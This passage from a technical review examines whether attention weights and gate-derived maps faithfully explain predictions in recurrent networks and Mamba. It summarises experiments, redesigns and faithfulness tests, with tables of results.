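If the alternative weights are as good as the originals, they should be equally useful in another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple word-by-word network like the one Jain and Wallace used for comparison. They gave it fixed attention weights from another source during training and testing, except in one version, where it learned its own.

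The last row of the table gives the F1 score of a program that labels every text positive, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
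| Every text labelled positive | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

The simple network did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also did better than an LSTM with equal weights on all four data sets. The alternative weights helped it much less, except on the anaemia records. On SST, the simple network with alternative weights did worse than a program that ignores the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result to two things: a large share of the records are positive and tend to contain a few telling words, and the alternative weights diverged less than on the other data sets.

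These results are good evidence that the LSTM's attention is not arbitrary and tends to pick out words that are informative on their own. But that is a different property from faithfulness. The network trained to attend elsewhere may have moved its evidence into the hidden states at uninformative words such as "was". Its attention map would then correctly show which hidden states it used, but a word-by-word network that received mainly the word "was" would have nothing to base a prediction on.

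The ordinary LSTM's weights may also give the simple network an unfair advantage. The LSTM computes them after processing the whole text, so they can reflect context that the simple network doesn't receive. In Yang and colleagues' hierarchical network, for instance, "good" had higher weights in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones. Weights like these would reveal part of the answer, and the simple network could use that information even if the LSTM itself hardly depended on the highlighted words.

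### Is changing the weights a proper causal experiment?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) apply the philosopher Woodward's account of causal explanation to the dispute. On this account, one variable causally explains another if changing the first would change the second while everything else that matters stays fixed. They call a change that meets this condition surgical.

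Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention weights do not allow surgical changes, because the earlier layers that determine the weights also affect the output through the hidden states. They therefore agree with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation, but for a broader reason. They hold that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation of an output, whatever the experiments find. They also reject the idea that an odd-looking map must be wrong, since the alternative weights might reveal a real but unintuitive causal link between words and output.

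Their conclusion seems too strong as a claim about the network itself. The permutation test keeps all the hidden states fixed and changes only the weights, so it measures only how much the output depends on the way the layer weighted these particular hidden states. Readers of an attention map usually want to know how the output depends on the words. The test doesn't measure that, because a different word would change both the hidden states and the weights.

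Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones. A classic example is the proof that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each bridge exactly once, which follows from the layout of the bridges and involves no causes. Averaging nearly identical vectors gives nearly the same result under any weights, and this might similarly explain why shuffling the weights often changes the prediction so little.

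### What the two sides conceded

Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to a few common attention designs, mainly on recurrent encoders, and did not test translation. They acknowledged that other forms of attention might give different results. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence that attention correlates weakly with gradients and deletions convincing. They also confirmed that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks, and said this should caution anyone who expects attention to reveal the one true link between input and output. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), an article for a general audience, they write that alternative weights are not necessarily as common as others have claimed, and that the value of attention depends on the task and the data.

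By then the two groups were working together. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), they agree, as they really always had, that it is misleading to overlay attention weights on the input words as an explanation when the hidden states mix information from the whole text.

Jain and Wiegreffe reviewed the dispute together at a 2023 workshop. According to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*, the organisers had asked researchers with often conflicting results on the same topic to reconcile them. Jain and Wiegreffe concluded that attention in LSTMs can serve as a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that no single answer fits all cases. Their agreement leaves open a practical question from Jain's earlier reply. He had asked why authors illustrate their papers with maps of a handful of examples if the trained attention layer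 as a whole deserves study, and not one set of weights.

Whether different weights give the same prediction seems to depend heavily on the task. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who changed the attention weights in recurrent networks for several tasks. When the input was a single text, as in sentiment classification, they found that the attention layer worked much like a gate and that its weights did not explain the output. In translation and language inference, where the network relates two sequences, changing the weights made performance significantly worse. Studies are hard to compare because most researchers choose one or two tasks and use different encoders. Bibal and colleagues also discuss work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that developers can train models to display misleading attention maps.

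## Redesigning the network so that its weights mean more

Many faults of attention maps come from how recurrent networks are built and trained. The networks' hidden states can be nearly alike, and a state may contain more information about neighbouring words than about its own. Between 2016 and 2021, several groups changed the networks to reduce these faults. Some altered the hidden states so that a weight on a state would be closer to a weight on its word. Others applied the weights to the inputs, or removed words before the network could use them.

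### Keeping hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making hidden states less alike. Their Orthogonal LSTM adds a step to the standard equations. It computes the usual hidden state, written ĥₜ here, and the sum of all the earlier states, sₜ. It then subtracts the part of ĥₜ that lies along that sum:

hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ · sₜ) / (sₜ · sₜ)) sₜ

Suppose the first state is (1, 0) and the LSTM computes (0.9, 0.5) for the second word. The extra step removes the 0.9 and keeps (0, 0.5). The sum of the states is now (1, 0.5). If the LSTM computes (1, 1) for the third word, the extra step turns it into (−0.2, 0.4), which is at right angles to the sum.

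The Diversity LSTM keeps the standard equations but adds λ times the conicity of the hidden states to the usual prediction loss. With λ set to 0.5 for most data sets, training pushes the states apart but still allows some similarity where it helps the prediction.

The table shows accuracy in per cent and conicity. The word-by-word network gives each word a vector that contains no information about the other words.

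| Data set | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Word-by-word | Conicity, Diversity | Conicity, Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| IMDb | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Quora | 78.7 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
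| bAbI 2 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 33.2 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The Diversity LSTM's conicity was 71% to 93% lower than the ordinary LSTM's, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The largest loss was on questions about CNN news articles. On SST, neither new design did better than the word-by-word network.

Both designs made the output depend more on the weights. Shuffling the weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary LSTM, and removing states in order of attention changed the decision sooner. Some of this follows from the training goal. If all the states have the same length, conicity equals the length of their plain average divided by the length of one state. At Quora's conicity of 0.04, equally weighted states would nearly cancel out and give the output layer almost no input. The prediction then has to depend on uneven weights,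 but this doesn't guarantee that the shaded words are the ones that matter.

The correlation between attention and gradients was on average 65% higher in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM. It rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a program to find, for each network, a small set of words that was enough for its prediction. In tweets about drug side effects, these words received 76% of the attention in the Diversity LSTM and 28% in the ordinary LSTM. In Amazon reviews, their share of the attention rose only from 35% to 40%, while their share of the text rose from 16% to 24%, so they received less attention relative to their number.

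Punctuation received far less attention than before, at 3.1% on Yelp and 3.4% on Quora. On Amazon it still received 13.8%, more than its share of the text.

Fifteen computer science graduates then compared the maps on 200 items from each of four data sets. They saw the input and both networks' predictions and maps, and chose the map that better explained the prediction. Three people judged each item, and the majority preferred the Diversity LSTM's map for 62.2% of SNLI items, 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 88.4% of Quora pairs and 99.0% of bAbI 1 questions. On Yelp, its advantage was larger for leaving out unimportant words (89.5%) than for including all the necessary ones (64.9%).

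These preferences measure only plausibility, because the graduates could not see what either network had used to make its prediction. They would probably have preferred a map without shaded full stops even if the hidden states at the full stops had determined the prediction.

### Tying each state to its word

Distinct states are not necessarily about their own words. Tutek and Šnajder therefore tried to make each hidden state preserve the word at its position. One version simply joins a copy of the word's embedding to the hidden state. Another, called tying, adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between each hidden state hₜ and its word's embedding eₜ:

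penalty = (δ / n) (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − eₙ‖²)

The number δ sets the strength of the penalty. A third version hides about 15% of the words at random and trains the same encoder to predict them from the hidden states at their positions.

The table gives F1 in per cent with additive attention. The figures in brackets show how many points F1 dropped when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the trained weights.

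| Data set | Ordinary BiLSTM | Joined embedding | Tying | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

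Joining the embedding made little difference except on the newsgroup posts, probably because the output layer can still use the mixed state instead. Tying had a clear effect on every data set and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Tutek and Šnajder count this greater sensitivity to changes in the attention map in favour of interpretability, because fewer alternative maps would give the same prediction.

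Stronger evidence comes from their test of giving one hidden state all the attention. With tying, the average probability of the predicted class fell from 0.89 to 0.62 for news items and from 0.71 to 0.59 for SST sentences, where 0.5 is neutral. Most words now had nearly neutral states, and only a few could produce a confident prediction on their own, which is much closer to what readers assume when they see a shaded sentence.

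Training the network to predict masked words is a less direct remedy. The network can recover a masked word only if the hidden state at that position contains information about the surrounding words, so this training rewards some of the mixing it is meant to reduce.

### Scaling each word by its role in the task

Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the hidden states alone and multiply each one by an extra score that depends only on the word, not on the sentence around it:

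context vector = α₁s₁h₁ + α₂s₂h₂ + … + αₙsₙhₙ

The idea comes from bag-of-words models, which give each word in the vocabulary a single weight wherever it occurs. In the simplest version, the model learns one number per vocabulary word, and sₜ is that number times the sum of the entries in the word's embedding. Of two more elaborate versions, one learns a number for every entry of the embedding and the other combines the entries with a convolution.

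Because of the extra score, the usual attention map no longer shows how much the layer scales each state. Suppose "not" has an attention weight of 0.15 and a score of 3, while "food" has a weight of 0.20 and a score of 0.5. The layer multiplies the state at "not" by 0.45 and the state at "food" by 0.10, but a map of the weights shades "food" more darkly. The score can also be negative, which reverses the direction of the state.

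The results fit this concern. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the words in each text by attention weight alone, or by weight times gradient, as Serrano and Smith had done. The gradient takes the extra score into account. They then deleted the top-ranked word and counted how often the decision changed. The table gives averages for LSTM encoders over five data sets and two kinds of attention, with the simplest version of scaling.

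| Measure | Ranking | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by deleting the top word | Weight | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| | Weight × gradient | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| Share of words deleted before the decision changed | Weight | 56% | 48% |
| | Weight × gradient | 44% | 20% |

Scaling made the top word a worse guide to the decision when words were ranked by attention weight alone. The large gains appear only when the weights are multiplied by the gradient, so a designer who uses scaling should display that product instead of the attention weights. Predictive performance was about the same with and without scaling.

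Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their product with leave-one-out scores, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The product needed fewer deletions to change the decision in 40 of 50 combinations of encoder, attention type and data set. However, they applied the other three measures to networks without scaling, and those measures usually needed fewer deletions on scaled networks too. Some of the product's advantage is therefore probably due to the scaled network's decisions being easier to change, not to a better ranking.

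### Weighting medical codes instead of hidden states

A more thorough solution is to keep recurrence out of the vectors that the attention layer averages. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, did this for health records, in which each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. Their network works in four steps:

1. It adds up the embeddings of the codes recorded at visit j to get a visit vector vⱼ, which contains nothing about other visits.
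2. A recurrent network reads the visit vectors from the latest to the earliest, and a softmax turns its outputs into one weight αⱼ per visit.
3. A second recurrent network reads them in the same order and produces a vector βⱼ for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1.
4. The context vector is the sum of αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) over all visits, and the output layer turns it into a risk.

The recurrent networks only produce weights, so the network's score splits exactly into one part per code. For a single disease, the output layer computes score = w · c + b, where c is the context vector. Each visit vector is a sum of code embeddings eₖ, so the score equals b plus, for every code k at every visit j,

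contribution = αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

Suppose a visit has α = 0.6 and β = (0.5, −0.8), and w is (1, 1). If the embedding for heart valve disease is (2, 0.5), multiplying it elementwise by β gives (1, −0.4). These entries sum to 0.6, and multiplying by α gives a contribution of 0.36. If the embedding for a skin disorder is (0.2, 0.3), the same steps give about −0.08. Both codes have the same visit weight, but heart valve disease raises the score while the skin disorder lowers it slightly. An ordinary attention map would shade the whole visit without showing either code's effect.

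Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure from 18 months of records, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed the disease than to one who did not. RETAIN scored 0.871, the same as a two-layer GRU, while logistic regression on code counts scored 0.790. RETAIN's main drawback was slower training, since it needed about 30 passes through the data and the GRU needed about 10.

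The evidence that people can interpret the result is much weaker, because it comes from one patient. This patient had skin problems for some time, then heart problems and finally heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction and the recent heart codes a lot, as a doctor would expect. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. The visit vectors don't depend on order, so the entire change came through α and β.

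### Looking back from inside the cell

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, started from a fault in gradients, not in attention maps. In a plain LSTM, each step back towards an early input multiplies the gradient by another factor. They show that the terms containing the recurrent weight matrices can die out, which leaves a factor of roughly

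oₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) ⊙ fₜ

where oₜ is the output gate, cₜ the memory cell and fₜ the forget gate. No part of this product is above 1. With a factor of 0.9 at each step, an input 70 steps back would keep only 0.0006 of its gradient. Strictly speaking, the direct path from one memory cell to the next shrinks the gradient only by the forget gate, so fading can be slower than the formula suggests. But gradients still fade unless the forget gates stay very close to 1.

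At every step, their remedy gives the LSTM a weighted average of all the inputs so far instead of the current input alone. A small attention layer computes several sets of weights over these inputs, and in the experiments the network averaged the results into one vector. Every early input then has a short path to the final output. The added computation grows with the square of the sequence length because each step uses all the earlier inputs.

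Ismail and colleagues tested this on artificial series of 100 steps, in which a block of informative values stood out against random noise. They mapped the gradient for every value and measured the map's overlap with the absolute input values on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an ideal map would score well below 1, because the input includes noise. The table gives accuracy, followed by overlap.

| Informative steps | LSTM | LSTM with attention over hidden states | LSTM with input-cell attention |
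|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100%, 0.019 | 100%, 0.045 | 100%, 0.110 |
| Position varies | 49.1%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.060 | 77.6%, 0.104 |

The first row is weak evidence of a fault in the gradient map. The LSTM classified the series barely better than chance, so it had probably not learned to use the early block, in which case a correct map would leave that block blank. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the LSTM must have used the middle block to reach 98.6% accuracy, yet its gradients did not show this. In the last row, input-cell attention gave the clearest maps but much lower accuracy than ordinary attention.

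Brain scans provided a more realistic test. People performed a task in a scanner and then rested, and the network had to identify the task from the scans. Scans from the rest period alone were not enough to identify it, but more than 70% of the values that the LSTM's gradients ranked highest came from that period. Removing the top 10% of values in this ranking lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the values that the input-cell network ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, which suggests that the LSTM's own gradients had missed much of what it used.

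These results also affect the debate about attention, because many tests compared attention weights with gradients. The networks in those tests had an attention layer, which gives every hidden state a direct path to the output and so reduces fading, as the middle column of the table shows. Gradients are a poorer standard for recurrent networks without an attention layer. Ismail and colleagues' maps show gradients, even though the new component is an attention layer.

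### Selecting words outright

A soft attention weight leaves every word in play. Hard selection removes most of the words and makes the network predict from the rest. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided the work between two recurrent networks. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a value zₜ of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A predictor receives only the words that the selector kept. Training minimises

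prediction error + λ₁ (number of words kept) + λ₂ (|z₂ − z₁| + |z₃ − z₂| + …)

The last term penalises each switch between kept and dropped words, which favours whole phrases. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text cause two switches, and three scattered words cause six. With λ₂ set to twice λ₁, as in the main experiment, the total penalties are 7λ₁ and 15λ₁.

The selector learns without labels showing which words are right. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, training draws random selections and makes those with a low total loss more likely, which is a noisy process. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, a 2022 survey, reports that Bastings and colleagues later improved performance with a way of drawing selections that gradients can pass through.

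Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. They counted how many of the selected words came from sentences that people had labelled as about the right aspect. For comparison, they took the words with the highest weights in an attention network, selecting a similar share of the text, between 7% and 14%.

| Aspect | Attention | Hard selection |
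|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 80.6% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| Palate | 65.3% | 80.2% |

They first had to choose reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated. Drinkers who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, so a network can predict one rating from remarks about the other. On ordinary reviews, a selector might correctly show that the predictor relied on such remarks and still do badly on this test, which measures agreement with people.

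Because training penalises every extra word, the selector may leave out evidence that repeats what it has already kept, which is a drawback for a moderator who wants to see every insult in a comment. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) added a second predictor to detect personal attacks from the dropped words alone. Training penalises the selector if this predictor detects one, so the selector has to keep all the insults. They also fixed the main predictor's output for a blank comment at a 5% probability of an attack, instead of about 50%.

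They compared the selections with passages that 40 students had highlighted in Wikipedia comments. The word-level F1 was 0.44 for the original design, 0.49 with the new default and 0.53 when the second predictor was added too. The average student scored 0.55 against the majority of the others. Accuracy at detecting attacks stayed at 95%, the same as for a recurrent network that reads the whole comment.

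In comments where the selector had kept several phrases, Carton and colleagues also removed one phrase at a time. Without the second predictor, this improved the training objective in 65% of cases, so the selector had kept more phrases than necessary. With the second predictor, it did so in 47% of cases. Carton and colleagues think the selector kept extra phrases as a hedge against uncertain predictions, since the few necessary phrases mattered a great deal.

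### Weights of exactly zero

Sparse attention, which lies between soft weights and hard selection, replaces the softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax, for example, subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to 1. For "dreadful slow service", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, while the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sparsemax map is easier to read, and it seems to show that "slow" and "service" played no part.

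Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse weights point to a small set of influential words in three text classification tasks, and found no convincing evidence that they do. The link between a word and the hidden state at its position was as weak as with ordinary attention, and sparsity may even have made attention less useful for understanding the model. In a BiLSTM, "slow" can affect the prediction through the hidden state at "dreadful", even when the weight at its own position is zero. Hard selection avoids this because it removes the word before the text reaches the predictor, while sparse attention removes a hidden state after the encoder has mixed the words.

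Recent work on Transformers is more favourable to sparsity. In a small experiment, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared two Transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both gave correct sums, but the ordinary one spread its attention widely. The sparse one first attended to the digits it had to add, and then to the carried digit only when there was one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also describes sparse training as a way to make Transformers' attention patterns readable, though this requires fine-tuning a trained model.

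The difference in architecture may explain the contrast. In a Transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so a zero weight blocks one of its routes. In an LSTM with attention on top, recurrence moves information between positions before attention is applied.

### Defects that remain

Hidden states can be distinct without each one storing its own word's information. If every state stored the previous word instead, the map would be shifted by one word, as in the German–English translation grid. Tying works against such a shift, but the output layer can still amplify a small trace of a neighbouring word. Tying also seems to have a weaker effect in deeper networks. On IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered a tied network's F1 by 43.3 points with one LSTM layer and by 21.3 points with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary and describe their method as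 "by no means foolproof". In both designs, the weights still don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

RETAIN shows the direction of each code's effect, but it calculates contributions with α and β held fixed, even though every code also helps to set those weights. When Choi and colleagues added two heart medications to the example patient's record, the risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The medications had negative contributions, but the contributions of heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank. A doctor who looked only at the bars for the medications would misjudge their total effect. Scaling the weights by word has a similar limitation, because the hidden states still mix information from different words, although the extra scores do not. Input-cell attention mixes inputs from different times before they reach the LSTM, and its maps still have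 the other faults of gradients, such as saturation.

Hard selection gives the firmest guarantee, since the predictor never receives the dropped words. But the selector processes the whole text, so its choices can carry information. For example, it could keep "the" in favourable reviews and "a" in unfavourable ones, and the predictor could learn this code. Carton and colleagues ran into a related problem, because their second predictor could detect that a comment contained an attack from the gaps alone. They solved this by swapping the gaps between comments in half of the training examples.

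Their main predictor may also weaken the guarantee. It processes every word normally but repeats its previous output for a dropped word, so that word could still affect the answer if it has already entered the predictor's internal memory. Even a strict version shows only which words the predictor received, not how it combined them or why the selector chose them. Carton and colleagues warn that such explanations give a model another way to be wrong, which people may find harder to notice than a wrong label, and may make moderators overconfident.

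## Attention maps computed from the gates of a recurrent network

Many recurrent networks have no attention layer, so they compute no attention weights to plot. But their gates control how much of each input stays in memory. Multiplying the relevant gate values gives a number for each earlier position, and researchers plot these numbers the same way they plot attention weights.

### Unrolling a linear recurrence

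The simplest example is a network whose memory is a single number:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

yₜ = cₜ hₜ

Here aₜ sets how much of the old memory stays, bₜ how much of the input xₜ enters, and cₜ how much of the memory reaches the output yₜ. If the memory starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives

h₃ = a₃a₂b₁x₁ + a₃b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weight of input s on output t is

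w(t, s) = cₜ (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ) bₛ

If every a is 0.5 and every b and c is 1, the weights at step 3 are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and here they total 1.75. They can also be negative. If b₁ were −1, the first weight would be −0.25, and a positive first input would lower the output.

A map of these weights, like an attention map, doesn't show the values that the weights multiply. If the inputs are 8, 1 and 1, they contribute 2, 0.5 and 1 to the output, so the first input contributes most even though it has the smallest weight and therefore the palest shade.

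If a, b and c are constants, setting an input to zero changes the output by exactly that input's contribution. In a gated network, however, a, b and c depend on the inputs. Suppose a₂ is 0.5 when the second input is 1, but would be 1 if that input were 0. Setting the second input to zero then preserves more of the first, so the output rises from 3.5 to 5 instead of falling to 3, as it would if the second input's contribution of 0.5 were simply removed. The weights correctly divide up the output that the network computed, but they don't predict its output for a different input.

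### The memory cell of an LSTM

The memory cell of an LSTM unrolls in the same way, entry by entry, with the forget gate f in place of a and the input gate i in place of b. After three words, the cell contains

f₃ ⊙ f₂ ⊙ i₁ ⊙ ĉ₁ + f₃ ⊙ i₂ ⊙ ĉ₂ + i₃ ⊙ ĉ₃

where ĉ is the new content at each word. In the earlier example of "The food was not good", the −0.8 that the network stored at "not" has shrunk to −0.72 at "good". An attention map can hide this term, but the unrolled cell shows it.

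The terms still don't fully separate the words, because the gates and the new content also depend on the previous hidden state. The term for "good" might be small only because "not" came before it and lowered the input gate. The weights are exact only if the gates and the new content stay at their values for this sentence.

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, tested whether LSTMs need this dependence on earlier states. They first computed the new content from the current word alone, then did the same for the gates. The table shows perplexity on a standard language-modelling test (lower is better) and BLEU for English–German translation.

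| Network | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 83.9 | 38.19 |
| New content from the current word only | 80.5 | 37.84 |
| New content and gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 36.98 |
| No gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 26.52 |

A designer can therefore make each term's content depend only on its own word with little loss in performance. But the simplified networks were trained separately, so their results don't show that an ordinary LSTM ignores earlier states. Even in the simplest version, each word's forget gate rescales the terms of all the words before it.

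Levy and colleagues also list three differences from attention. Every entry of the memory cell has its own weight for each word, so a cell with 256 entries gives 256 maps. A word's weight can only shrink as the network reads on, which favours nearby words. The weights can add up to as much as the number of words in the text, except in designs such as the GRU, whose memory is a weighted average.

In an early use of the unrolled cell, *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) compared two ways of scoring words to find phrases that influence an LSTM's predictions. The simpler one measures how much the cell changes when the network reads a word. If "good" adds 0.30 to the entry in the example, the entry goes from −0.80 to −0.42, a change of 0.38. The extra 0.08 comes from forgetting part of "not", but this method counts it toward "good". The second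 method avoids this error by using the unrolled terms, −0.72 for "not" and 0.30 for "good". Both methods then pass the values through the tanh function and the output gate to estimate each word's effect on the class.

To check the scores, they collected the phrases with the highest average scores and built a classifier that searches a text for these phrases and returns the class of the highest-ranked match. On Yelp reviews, its accuracy was 86.5% with phrases from the unrolled cell, 81.2% with the simpler scores and 65.0% with gradients, while the LSTM reached 95.3%. On the shorter SST sentences, the simpler scores did slightly better than the unrolled cell (77.4% against 76.2%). These figures measure agreement with the correct labels, not with the LSTM's predictions, so they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

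### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, is closer to the linear example than an LSTM is, because its a, b and c depend on the current input to the layer but not on the layer's memory. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) supports this distinction. It reports that linear recurrent networks with multiplicative interactions could learn to act as attention layers without a softmax, but trained LSTMs and GRUs did not, and an LSTM would need a very specific configuration to do so.

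In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unrolled Mamba's recurrence into a grid of weights they call hidden attention, with one row for each output position and one column for each input position. A Mamba layer splits its input into many channels, each with its own grid. The smallest Vision Mamba, a classifier that reads an image as a sequence of patches, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable Transformer has three attention grids per layer.

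Ali and colleagues average the grids over the channels and then combine the layers to get a single map. Positive and negative weights can cancel in this average. When they draw individual grids, they take absolute values, which removes the signs, and apply min–max scaling. They acknowledge that some columns that stand out in the pictures actually have little activity. They also found that patches near the position that supplies the network's answer tended to have more influence, so a patch may be bright partly because of its place in the sequence.

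### Adding the rest of the layer

In a Mamba layer, a short convolution mixes each position with a few earlier ones before the recurrence, and a gate multiplies the result afterward. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) also write the convolution and the gate as grids and multiply them with the recurrence's grid. They do the same for two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. In RWKV, the weights do sum to 1 before the gate is applied, because the recurrence divides by their total.

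Both papers test the maps by masking between 10% and 90% of an image's pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area is better when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first, since accuracy should then fall quickly, and a larger area is better when the lowest-ranked pixels are masked first. Raw maps use the weights unchanged, rollout multiplies the grids of successive layers, and attribution also uses gradients for the predicted class.

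| Masking order and map | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, full layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first, raw | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Highest first, rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Highest first, attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest first, raw | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Lowest first, rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Lowest first, attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

Ali and colleagues warn against using such figures to call one model more explainable than another. Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its figures in both masking orders. That sensitivity can't explain the difference between the two Mamba columns, though, because the full-layer maps did better in both orders. This is fairly strong evidence that a map should include the whole layer.

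The researchers also checked how well the maps outline the main object in an image. Attribution maps classified 72.4% of pixels correctly with the recurrence alone and 79.6% with the full layer. Leaving out only the gate gave 75.1%, and leaving out only the convolution gave 70.0%, so a formula that covers more of the layer can still do worse than the recurrence alone. This test measures how plausible the maps look, not whether they show what the classifier used, since a classifier may rely on something outside the object. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a watermark in Chinese influenced the prediction.

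### Later tests of faithfulness

Their method, MambaLRP, starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same, rather than drawing the hidden attention. To make this work, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold Mamba's input-dependent a, b and c constant, just as the unrolled weights do. They compared the methods on Vision Mamba by masking parts of an image, starting with either the least or the most relevant, and measuring how much more slowly the output score fell when the least relevant went first. A higher result is better, and a random ranking scored about 0. Hidden attention scored 2.43 with rollout and 2.68 with attribution. MambaLRP scored 4.72, but only 0.14 without the rule that holds a, b and c constant. Treating the gates as constants can thus give a much better ranking, even though they affect the output.

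The ranking of methods changed when Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, tested them on a task with a known answer. They trained small Mamba models to copy a string of 50 tokens and checked whether each copied token had high weights on its source or the positions next to it. They also compared maps from German–English translation with word alignments made by people. Their method, LaTIM, computes the vector that each token contributes to a layer's output and uses the vector's length as the weight. The table gives average precision for copying, where higher is better, and alignment error for the small translation models, where lower is better.

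| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Alignment error, Mamba-1 | Alignment error, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.50 | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

MambaLRP did best in the masking test but worst in the copying test. Masking measures the effect on the final output, while the copying test checks for a known pattern. Pitorro and Treviso also took the hidden attention and LaTIM grids from the layer where the model had learned to copy. These two methods had an advantage in the translation test too, because each could use its best layer while MambaLRP had to combine all of them. Even so, hidden attention did badly, probably in part because it omits the size of what the weights multiply.

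LaTIM isn't exact either, because Mamba applies a nonlinear function after the convolution. When Pitorro and Treviso removed that function and trained the model further, the approximation error fell to zero and translation quality hardly changed.

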